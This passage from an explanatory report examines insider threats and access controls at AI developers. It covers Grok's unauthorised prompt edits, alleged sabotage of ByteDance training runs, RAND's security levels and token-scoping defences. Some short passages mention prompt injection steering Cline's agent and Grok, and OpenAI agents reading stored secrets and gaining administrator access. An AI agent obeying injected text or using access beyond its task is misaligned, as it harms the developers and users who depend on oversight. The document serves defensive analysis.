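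Stolen credentials are the more likely route from a tool to a model. Malicious code inserted into one company's release pipeline could run on a machine at an AI developer and find a key to the storage where the developer keeps its model weights. The attacker could then copy the weights, or replace them if the key also permits writing. No public account of the Amazon Q, Cline or LiteLLM incidents reports that this happened, though the LiteLLM malware did collect cloud keys from every machine it could reach.

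## What can an insider change without approval?

An insider can change whatever their credentials allow, unless the system requires someone else's approval. An employee of Elon Musk's company xAI rewrote a public chatbot's instructions this way, and an intern at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, interfered with a colleague's training runs.

Most of the intruders described so far needed a stolen token or a software flaw, but an employee needs neither. An employee of a pharmacy chain who has permission to edit its AI assistant's system prompt can delete the line about doses. Requiring a second person to approve edits could prevent this, but stronger passwords or shorter-lived tokens would not.

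Insiders don't have to be malicious to cause this problem. Priya may sincerely believe that the line annoys customers. Even if nearly all employees are careful, the risk grows with the number who can act alone. Suppose each of $n$ people has a small, independent chance $p$ of making an unapproved change in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, this comes to about 1% for 10 people and 18% for 200.

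### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Grok is xAI's chatbot, which also replies to posts on Elon Musk's social network, X. In February 2025, X users noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could see it because xAI let users read the prompt.

Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out.

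Babuschkin added that the system was "working as it should". This is fair about detection, since openness let outsiders spot the instruction, but the employee had been able to give it to a public chatbot without anyone's agreement. Unlike a habit of asking first, a check on the server also applies to newcomers who haven't learned the habit.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of Grok, the xAI bot that replies to people on X. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or video games. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about South African farmers. She told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2025), that the replies made nearly identical points, although a chatbot's answers normally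 vary. She concluded that someone had written the response into the system. xAI fixed the bot the same day.

The company explained itself late on Thursday, in a statement that VentureBeat reproduces. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and said that somebody had "circumvented" its existing review process for prompt changes. It promised three measures:

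- xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.
- Additional checks would ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- A team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems had missed.

"Circumvented" could mean, for example, that xAI expected employees to get a review but its servers did not require one, or that the employee had emergency permission to edit the live system. In either case, the employee reached "change in production", the last of the six levels of access, and the server accepted an edit that no reviewer had approved.

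xAI did not name the person, publish the wording of the change or explain how it got past the review. It also didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Around the same time, Grok had questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

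The only public evidence that the change was unauthorised is xAI's own statement. Grok generated replies attributing the change to a "rogue employee", but these are not further evidence. Its replies echoed views that Musk had shared on X, but no public evidence connects him to the change.

### The July update

A company's own changes can do as much damage as an employee acting alone. Less than two months after xAI's promises, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", which xAI this time blamed on its own update.

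The Grok update took effect at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to Maginative (2025). In an apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI described it as a change to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning code that runs before the bot answers. The company said the change was independent of the underlying language model and active for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* adds that the update introduced "deprecated code", meaning old code marked for removal. The update made Grok susceptible to X users' posts, including extremist ones.

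xAI had also made Grok's official instructions more permissive. Over the holiday weekend before the incident, it told the chatbot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports. This instruction was public, and xAI never described it as unauthorised.

Requiring review of every change might not have prevented any of this. A reviewer checks whether a change does what the company wants, and xAI apparently wanted a less cautious chatbot. To catch the problem, someone would have had to test the new version on real posts from X and read the replies.

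The underlying model may also have been part of the cause, although xAI's apology described it as separate from the update. On 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Musk and the apology could both be partly right if the model already tended to produce such text and the update brought it out. In that case, reversing the update would have removed the trigger but left the tendency in the model's weights.

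### Did xAI keep its promises?

xAI kept its promise to publish Grok's prompts, though not completely. In *Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025)*, a comparison of eight AI developers from November 2025, only xAI and Anthropic published the system prompts of their main products. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, found that xAI regularly released the full text for several versions of Grok, including the bot on X. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published nothing comparable.

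But a published prompt may differ from the one the company is actually running. Suppose the pharmacy chain posts its assistant's instructions on its website. If Priya deletes the line about doses through the admin dashboard, the website will still show it until somebody updates the page. Until then, a customer who reads the page will wrongly conclude that the assistant refers questions about doses to a pharmacist.

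In explaining the antisemitic posts Grok made in July, xAI blamed an instruction not to be afraid of offending people "who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison could not find that instruction in the history of xAI's published prompts, so anyone relying on them before the incident would have missed it. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he concluded that xAI was publishing its prompts by hand and that this was "clearly not adequate".

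Willison suggested that xAI automatically update the public copy of its prompts whenever it puts a new one into use. This would prevent accidental omissions, but it would do less against an insider who can edit the live system directly, because that edit might bypass the publishing step.

Users can roughly check the prompt by asking the chatbot for it and comparing the answer with the published version. But models sometimes invent the answer, and not every version will give one. Willison passed on a report that Grok 4 Heavy refused to reveal its instructions, but later added that a display fault might be the cause.

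The *grok-prompts* entry in SourcePulse's directory of open-source projects shows that xAI's collection of prompts was still online about a year after the company created it. The entry doesn't prove that the files match what Grok receives today.

Outsiders can't test xAI's promise that employees cannot change the prompt without review. They would need to see the settings on xAI's servers, or watch an employee try to do so alone and fail.

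The July incident was an early test of the monitoring xAI had promised. Grok's replies were public and so extreme that any employee who read them should have recognised the problem, yet the update stayed active for 16 hours. It is unclear when staff first noticed, so they may have been slow to see the posts, find the cause or decide what to do.

A later incident looks better for xAI but is weaker evidence. In August 2026, X users wrote false accusations against Musk in their own profiles and got Grok to repeat them. IBTimes UK reported in *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* that the posts disappeared quickly. But X may have removed them through its ordinary moderation, and nobody had changed Grok's instructions, so their quick removal doesn't show that xAI would notice an unauthorised edit.

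Staffing is another reason for doubt. Two people told the Washington Post that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, according to Enikos' *Grok*. That team was responsible for preventing severe harms, such as users building cyberweapons, but a separate group may have monitored Grok's replies.

### Interference with training at ByteDance

A change to a system prompt affects the public within minutes. Interference with training can damage the model's weights and may go unnoticed for months.

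During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error. In its simplest form, each step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after step $t$, $L$ measures the error and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, so the minus sign makes the model better. Someone who can edit the training code can make the model worse instead, or simply stop the program and waste the computing time.

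ByteDance dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024. The case became public in October through online rumours that an intern had attacked the company's large language model, affecting more than 8,000 graphics processors and causing losses of over $10 million. ByteDance confirmed a serious breach of discipline but called those figures "seriously exaggerated", according to NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*. The company said the intern had disrupted one research project in its commercial technology team, without affecting its products or main language models.

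According to an internal ByteDance notice of 5 November 2024, Tian wrote and altered code in June and July to attack his team's training tasks because he was unhappy with how the team allocated its resources. UDN's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬* cites a ByteDance insider as saying that the company sued because Tian had repeatedly denied responsibility, blamed other interns and complained to the police about false rumours.

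Tian has since admitted part of it. In a podcast released on 12 October 2026, he said that a new intern had been taking other people's computing resources and stopping their programs, and that the team's leader had done nothing about it. So he had GPT write a program to stall or stop the intern's tasks. He said he used it about five times in ten days and didn't touch anyone else's experiments.

Several former colleagues dispute this. On the day of the podcast, they published a statement accusing Tian of sabotaging two projects from March 2024 until the end of July. Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) reports their claim that he first damaged LlamaGen, a research project led by interns, and later Goku, a larger video generation project. Some of his alleged changes made training increase the model's error, while others made faults appear unpredictably, so colleagues could not reproduce them.

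The two sides therefore disagree about the kind of interference as well as the number of incidents. A stopped program is easy to notice and restart. Corrupted training can make researchers doubt their own ideas, because tampering with the code and using a poor method both produce a model that learns badly.

The colleagues' account has some support. iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked the backgrounds of three people who signed the statement and found that all three had been interns at ByteDance and two were joint first authors on Goku. They were in a position to know what had happened, and they describe particular files found in Tian's own directory. But they present the evidence themselves, and no independent expert is known to have examined the original machines. Tian has an obvious interest in a milder version, but the colleagues also have a grievance, and their statement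 warns investors about Tian's new company, which has raised nearly $30 million.

ByteDance describes a longer campaign than Tian admits to and a shorter one than his colleagues allege. The company had reasons both to reassure the public that the damage was limited and to stress in court that the attack was serious.

### The lawsuit

Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that ByteDance asked a court in Beijing's Haidian district for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The damages it sought were about a ninth of the rumoured loss.

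The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. It rejected the claim for 8 million yuan and the demand for an apology. Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reports that he also had to forfeit all his wages, according to iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian describes the 500,000 yuan as equal to his three years' wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so the forfeited wages may be part of that sum.

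ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open in October 2026. The first court found that Tian broke his contract, which he accepts. The reported outcome doesn't settle whether the interference lasted ten days or several months.

### Who noticed, and how quickly?

An insider's access can outlast the work it was meant for. In 2024 a technology company in Beijing told its AI short-drama department to move its data to new servers, after which staff would lose access to the old ones. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026) reports that an engineer surnamed Wang acknowledged the message, but his old password still worked about a month after the deadline. He logged in, started deleting another department's files, and went home.

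The company had announced the end of Wang's access but had not removed it. Maintenance staff noticed the deletion 17 hours after he ran the command, by which time it had erased 89 terabytes of training material and models. He claimed to have thought the files were useless, but prosecutors found that he wanted the space to run an acquaintance's model on the company's machines. In March 2026 a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal.

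These cases came to light in different ways:

| Case | Who noticed | What they noticed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | X users | The instruction itself, in the prompt | Unknown; xAI says it acted as soon as users complained |
| Grok, May 2025 | X users | Replies about South Africa to unrelated questions | Less than a day |
| Grok, July 2025 | Unclear, though the posts were public | Antisemitic posts | 16 hours |
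| ByteDance, 2024 | Teammates | Altered code on one machine | Ten days, up to two months or over four months, depending on the account |
| Beijing deletion, 2024 | Maintenance staff | A fault in the system | 17 hours |

The February and May changes to Grok were easy to find because Grok has many users and the changes were conspicuous. Golbeck thought that whoever made the May change had mistakenly made the response appear much more often than intended. An insider who altered only Grok's answers to questions about South African politics might have escaped notice for much longer, because the people asking would have expected the subject to come up.

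At ByteDance no customer was using the models, so the researchers had to find the interference themselves. According to the former colleagues, they spent May to July 2024 rerunning tasks and searching logs for the cause of Goku's faults. On 30 July they happened to find altered code on one machine. Login records showed that only its owner and Tian had used the machine, and a day later they found suspicious files in Tian's directory. Tian says that the company quickly withdrew his access after discovering him (interview quoted in 杨 (2026), *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*).

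The login records helped as soon as somebody had a reason to look at them. Until then, the team had treated the faults as ordinary bugs. Former team members say Tian took part in the meetings about the faults, where he could have heard which explanations the team was considering and steered it away from the right one.

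## Who could carry out such attacks, and how much protection do developers promise?

Attackers who could reach an AI developer's internal tools range from a hobbyist with a few free days to a foreign intelligence service. An employee may already have all the access they need. Developers publicly promise less protection against states than against criminals. Their promises mostly cover the theft of a model's weights, with much less about changes to the software around it.

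### Five classes of attacker

Anthropic and Google both refer to a classification by RAND, an American research organisation. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, about what it would take to prevent model theft. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation and defined a security level to match each class.

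| Class of attacker | Resources for one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Ordinary commercial security products and access controls |
| 2. Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Current best practice throughout the company, with weights kept only on servers |
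| 3. Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | Few people with access to the weights, and approval from several people for sensitive actions |
| 4. Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage for the weights, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
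| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Enough protection to claim plausibly that it would stop most such operations |

RAND says levels 1 to 4 will "likely" stop the attackers they are meant for, but for level 5, the highest, it makes only the weaker claim shown in the table.

Insiders are in the same class as criminal gangs because defending against either takes a similar investment. A company that aims for level 2 is therefore not planning for attacks by its own staff, although RAND calls such attacks one of the biggest risks at that level.

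None of the incidents described so far needed a state's resources. The group behind the March attack on LiteLLM probably belongs in class 3, as do the ByteDance intern and the xAI employee who changed Grok's instructions. The Hacktron researchers reached OpenAI's repository in under 72 hours and reportedly spent less than $3,000 on model usage, which puts them close to class 2 if their months of preparation don't count. But public cases are a poor guide to what states do. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

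### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND lists 38 methods that a thief could use, which it calls attack vectors, and groups them into nine categories. Several match incidents at AI companies:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Attacking software that lacks an existing fix, as on OpenAI's forum |
| Compromising credentials | Using exposed keys, as Storm-2139 allegedly did |
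| Undermining the access control system | Finding a flaw in the login or encryption itself |
| Bypassing the access control system | Taking advantage of a wrong setting or a poorly protected copy |
| AI-specific attacks | Using a prompt to make a system run code, as Cline's sorting agent allowed |
| Difficult access to data or networks | Eavesdropping, or reading the signals that equipment gives off |
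| Physical access | Planting a device in an office or breaking in |
| Supply chain attacks | Altering software that the developer uses, such as the Trivy scanner |
| Human intelligence | Bribing an employee or getting a spy hired |

Strong defences in one category provide little protection in the others, and attackers often combine several methods. For example, the Hacktron researchers used an unpatched library to obtain tokens that gave access to too many services.

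The experts estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. They mostly agreed about digital attacks and weaker attackers. They disagreed more about spying, break-ins and the abilities of states, so levels 4 and 5 are based on less agreement than the lower levels. The scores are also averages of expert opinion, and nobody has tested the levels by measuring how often attacks succeed at each one.

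### Why code is harder to isolate than weights

In July 2026, RAND extended the framework to *algorithmic insights*, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to steal them, in the same nine categories. Six of the methods are new, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder and getting secrets out of a former employee. The insights exist in source code, documents, messages and experimental systems, as well as in people's heads (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, 2026).

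A company can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers and let most staff use the model without being able to copy it. But programmers have to read and edit code, so more people need access to it, and copies end up on laptops and in chat messages.

The files are also much smaller. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes. Suppose a server lets out at most one megabyte a second. A thief copying a model of two terabytes would need

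$$t = \frac{2 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes}}{10^{6} \text{ bytes per second}} = 2 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 23 \text{ days}$$

and security staff would have three weeks to notice. A 100-kilobyte file of training code would get out in a tenth of a second, and an engineer could simply remember the main idea.

The remedy that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues emphasise most is *compartmentalisation*, which means dividing information so that few people or machines hold all of it. They propose five levels of protection for insights, to be added to those for weights:

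| Level | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Monitoring of the most important computers for signs of intrusion |
| 2 | Sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Formal compartments with lists of approved people; monitoring for unusual behaviour by staff |
| 4 | Two people present for access to the most sensitive work; separate encryption for each compartment |
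| 5 | Isolated buildings, government-style vetting, no remote work and limits on travel |

OpenAI's monorepo is hard to reconcile with level 3, because an agent that needs one folder can read the others too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal coding assistants may show people information they don't have permission to see. At level 4, they would ban assistants that run outside the company's own machines.

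The first two levels cost little, and the researchers think most leading developers may already meet them. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company works and might require government help. The 20 experts they consulted disagreed about whether these changes would be worthwhile. Those from the intelligence world mostly thought measures such as soundproof rooms and shielded buildings were essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the cost.

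A company may choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. This could be sensible if thieves mainly want the weights. It would be riskier if the company also fears sabotage, because someone who can edit the training code can change the next model without touching the stored weights.

### A standard for theft, not alteration

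Both RAND frameworks are about theft. The 2024 report excludes *integrity* (protection against unauthorised changes), and the 2026 report covers it only where it overlaps with secrecy.

A company could protect its model weights from the most capable states and still leave a single employee able to rewrite a system prompt. xAI now publishes Grok's system prompt, so there is little reason to steal it, but an unapproved edit can still change what the chatbot tells the public.

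Some of RAND's measures would help against alteration anyway:

| Measure | Where it appears | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by several people for sensitive actions | Level 3 for weights | One insider or stolen account can't act alone |
| Frequent comparison of systems with a known good copy | Level 3 for weights | Exposes changes that nobody approved |
| Checking outside packages and fixing their versions | Level 3 for insights | Makes it harder for an altered package to get in |
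| Reproducible builds | Level 4 for insights | Anyone with the source code can rebuild the program and check that the results match |

Other measures, such as limits on outgoing data, would do almost nothing to stop someone from deleting a line from a system prompt. These limits slow down a thief who has terabytes to copy, but deleting the line only requires sending in a small edit.

An integrity standard would have to cover weights and secrets, but also system prompts, filters, agent permissions and the code that trains and serves models, even when these are public. It would also have to rank attackers by what they could merge, release or change in production, since many people can read a file that they can't edit. And it should set a target for how quickly a company notices and reverses a change. Unlike the theft of a copy, an edit can be undone, so the harm depends heavily on how long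 the edit lasts.

### What Anthropic promises

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous capabilities they watch for and the protections they will add if a model has them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its current protections, known as ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level"). It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" (security level 4) for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. But it says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

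GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer slows down to add protections and others don't, the less careful ones may take the lead. This is a serious argument about pausing development or paying for isolated buildings, but it is much weaker for basic controls on internal tools, because requiring a second person to approve prompt changes adds little burden whatever competitors do.

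In May 2025 Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard covers. It reasoned that the weapons threats it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a prompt jailbreak than from theft. It also reasoned that few employees would be able to steal the weights. The current policy builds on ASL-3, so this exclusion presumably still applies to the minimum that Anthropic promises. However, the reasoning is about theft, so it doesn't show that the risk of a skilled employee altering a model is small.

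Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much stricter about insiders. Once models can automate AI research, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious employees with the highest level of access couldn't use the developer's models to cause a catastrophe. The developer would have to account for unauthorised changes to models and for internal tools with fewer restrictions than public products. Anthropic also thinks the controls should apply even to the chief executive. Its own plan for that stage is less demanding. The company would keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders.

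### What Google promises

In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to the models of its laboratory Google DeepMind, the company recommends a security level for each dangerous capability:

| What the model can do | Recommended level |
|---|---|
| Give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation | 2+ |
| Substantially speed up AI research | 3 |
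| Automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams | 4, if the whole field adopts it |

Google added level 2+, which combines RAND's level 2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, such as background checks for staff with sensitive access and reviews of training data for signs of tampering. Level 2+ therefore covers some of the insiders that RAND's level 2 leaves out.

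Level 2+ is not meant to stop states. Google accepts that states might want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but thinks stronger security would probably hold back innovation too much. It hopes that automated defences would limit the damage if such a model leaked.

Google explicitly aims to prevent unauthorised changes to model weights as well as theft, because someone who can alter the weights may be able to remove the model's safeguards. But it measures this protection on RAND's scale, which RAND designed to rate protection against theft. Google follows only the goals of RAND's levels and chooses its own measures to meet them. Neither Google nor Anthropic sets a security level for system prompts or source code.

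Google may also go ahead with a model whose security falls short of the recommended level if it judges that security adequate, for instance because other developers protect similar models no better. If several companies reasoned this way, each could justify weak security by pointing to the others.

### OpenAI and the European code

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability, including biological and chemical weapons. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that a model with "High" capability in biological and chemical weapons must have security controls. It adds that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do about a model that reached the next threshold, "Critical".

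In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that later that month the company was tightening permissions and network access across its research systems and preparing a new version of the framework. OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards.

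The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models, and developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, developers should state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and should include insiders and non-state outsiders. This minimum is close to RAND's class 3. Developers must then choose measures that meet their stated goal.

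OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 as its public summary for the code and to comply with a Californian law on AI transparency. OpenAI (2026) says that the older Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach and that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires.

### What can outsiders check?

Outsiders can check what developers have promised much more easily than whether they keep those promises. For example, Anthropic publishes a list of changes to its policy, so anyone can see when it excluded more insiders from the attackers it promises to protect against. But these documents don't show who is allowed to edit a system prompt, or whether the server would refuse an unapproved edit.

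RAND describes its security levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company that claims to have reached level 3 is relying on its own judgement unless it invites someone else to test the claim.

Anthropic promises more outside scrutiny than Google's framework does. It promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with sensitive details removed from the public version. Outside experts with no financial interest in the company must review a report if it covers a model that has reached the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The trust that helps govern Anthropic can also ask for a review at other times. About once a year, another outside firm is to check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether they worked.

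Google tests its security by having people try to break in, but its own governance bodies decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 version, welcomes the higher security level but criticises the company's reliance on internal judgement.

### Is the skill needed falling?

AI has reduced the skill needed for some parts of an attack, but the evidence from 2026 doesn't show that a novice could carry out a whole one. Claude wrote the difficult program that got the Hacktron researchers into OpenAI's forum, but the researchers chose the target and carried out the later steps themselves. OpenAI's warning about Astra suggests that models will do more of this work, though the warning is based on the company's own tests and expert assessments of the model's abilities, not on a study of what unskilled people can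 do with it.

There is stronger evidence that AI agents can carry out much of an attack by themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access inside the company's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

Many attacks have never needed much skill. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, wrong settings and weaknesses in the software supply chain, mainly because defenders make mistakes. AI may help such attackers most by correcting their errors. A coding model might have caught the syntax error that stopped malicious code in Amazon Q from deleting users' files, or the bug that led a user to discover the malicious code attackers added to LiteLLM in March.

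Attackers can also make more attempts when an attack is cheaper. RAND estimates the feasibility of a single operation. If 50 people independently try an attack that has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%.

RAND defines its security levels by the attackers they should stop, so a company can fall to a lower level without changing its defences. If one person with an AI model can do the work of ten professionals, that person belongs in class 3, even with a budget of a few thousand dollars. Defences that would have stopped a lone attacker in 2024 may then no longer meet level 2.

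The classes also describe groups of people, and an AI agent inside a company doesn't fit neatly into any of them. It may have an employee's access, work much faster, and need neither money nor a motive that an investigator would recognise. Anthropic already counts AI systems among the insiders it plans to monitor through logs.

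## Which access controls would have stopped these attacks?

Ordinary access controls would have stopped most of these attacks or limited the damage, but no single control would have stopped them all. In some incidents the server failed to check whether an account had permission. In others the check worked, but the intruder used a stolen token from an account that had permission. Developers can reduce the danger from stolen tokens by limiting what each token can do and how long it lasts.

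Many of these controls apply the principle of least privilege. In 1975 the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. They also wanted systems to start from no access and add permissions, so that a forgotten rule would lock someone out instead of letting someone in. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes both recommendations and argues that coding agents routinely reverse the default. Once installed, an agent has the same access to files, credentials and the network as the person running it, and it also reads text written by strangers.

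### A permission check on every request

A server should check permissions on every request, even if the client has already checked them. It should confirm that the token is genuine and still valid, identify the account it belongs to, and refuse the request unless a rule allows that account to take this action on this particular object. If the reports about Claude Mythos Preview are right, the vendor environment skipped that last step.

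The rule can also require another person's approval. For example, the server that held Grok's system prompt could have rejected any edit that a second account had not approved.

Agents need more detailed checks because they choose their own steps. Suppose the pharmacy's stock agent has a tool for paying suppliers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes several levels at which software could limit it:

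- The chain can hide the payment tool from agents that never pay anyone.
- Before each payment, software can check whether the current task requires one.
- It can check the recipient and the amount.
- It can remove bank details from the result before the model reads it.
- If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, that agent can receive fewer permissions.

A valid token alone settles none of these questions. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec* makes the same point about logins for agents' tools. The point is sound, though the company that published it sells authorisation software.

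### Tokens that work for one service only

A login service can include in each token the name of the service the token is for, known as the token's *audience*. A service that receives a token must reject it if the audience doesn't match its own name, even if the token is genuine and hasn't expired.

This check would probably have stopped the Hacktron researchers at OpenAI's forum, because ChatGPT would have rejected the forum's tokens. The public record doesn't show whether those tokens specified the wrong audience, specified none, or specified the right one and ChatGPT failed to check it.

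The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, is a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. It requires a server to check that each token was issued for that server, and forbids it from passing a client's token on to another service. According to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*, the rules on which server a token is meant for date from June 2025, but WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, writes that many developers still leave out this check.

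A client can also ask for a token limited to one service and receive a broader one. An IETF draft warns that a login service may ignore the requested limit. Under the existing standard, the client can't reliably detect this from the response.

Developers can also tie a token to the program that received it. To use the token, the program has to prove, usually with a secret key, that the login service gave it the token. A thief who copies the token but not the key can't use it. *OAuth 2.0 Security BCP* (Lodderstedt, 2025) lists these *sender-constrained* tokens, along with audience restrictions, as defences against the misuse of stolen tokens.

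### Credentials that expire

A short-lived credential limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that agents hold no long-lived secrets. A separate service would issue a new credential for each operation, so a credential that ended up in a log would soon stop working. Plumb notes that GitHub already does something similar for apps that connect to it, giving them tokens that expire after an hour.

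The combined effect of fewer permissions and a shorter lifetime can be large. Suppose one credential can read 400 repositories for 720 hours, or 30 days. It exposes

$$400 \times 720 = 288{,}000 \text{ repository-hours}$$

A credential's exposure can be measured in repository-hours, the number of repositories it can read multiplied by the hours it remains valid. This measures how much a thief could reach but doesn't account for how likely theft is, and a credential with narrow access may be just as easy to steal as one with broad access. It also counts all repositories equally, whether or not they hold training code.

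Counting repository-hours also overstates the benefit of short credential lifetimes. If an agent works in one repository all month and receives a new credential every hour, its credentials expose 720 repository-hours in total. That is still a 400th of the original figure, but all of the improvement comes from the narrower scope. An intruder who stays on the agent's machine can steal each new credential as it arrives. Expiry helps most when the thief stole only one credential or has since lost access to the machine.

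In Cline's case, a token with a one-hour lifetime would have expired days before the attacker used it. Expiry would not have helped with LiteLLM's October release, because the attackers used engineers' accounts to make the pipeline publish for them.

### Why permissions can't divide a monorepo

A one-hour credential for OpenAI's monorepo would also count as just one repository-hour of exposure, though it would give access to the code of many projects. GitHub can't limit read access to part of a repository. Git, the program GitHub is built on, records each version as a snapshot of all the folders together, and people normally copy the whole repository.

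On GitHub, a company can set different approval rules for different folders, such as requiring the owners of the training code to approve any edit to it. But as Plumb points out, these rules restrict what an account can change or merge, not what it can see.

To keep some people or agents from reading part of a monorepo on GitHub, a company has to move that part into another repository with its own access list. Erik Avakian, the former state security chief whom Plumb interviewed, thinks a company should do this when two pieces of code need different security boundaries.

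Splitting a monorepo into separate repositories makes shared code harder to maintain. Savkin's *The Monorepo Advantage for AI Agents* explains that projects in a monorepo can use each other's code directly, whereas separate repositories share it by publishing packages. Suppose OpenAI moved a function used by 30 projects into a separate repository. An engineer who changed it would have to publish a new version, and each project would have to adopt that version in its own pull request. The old version would have to keep working until every project had switched. An agent that could read only one of the repositories also couldn't check how the others used the function.

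Savkin's company sells tools for monorepos, so it has a reason to stress these drawbacks. They are real, but their severity depends on which code the AI developer separates. Moving a small set of secret training methods that few other projects use into a separate repository would cause far fewer problems than giving every project its own.

A company can also limit which files the agent can read on the machine where it works. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) studies this for a research codebase and the coding agent Claude Code. The compiler needs every file to build the program, but the agent may need only some of them. Such a limit could keep the agent from reading secret files during ordinary work. It would not stop a thief who used the employee's stolen GitHub token to download the repository to another computer.

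### A separate identity for each coding agent

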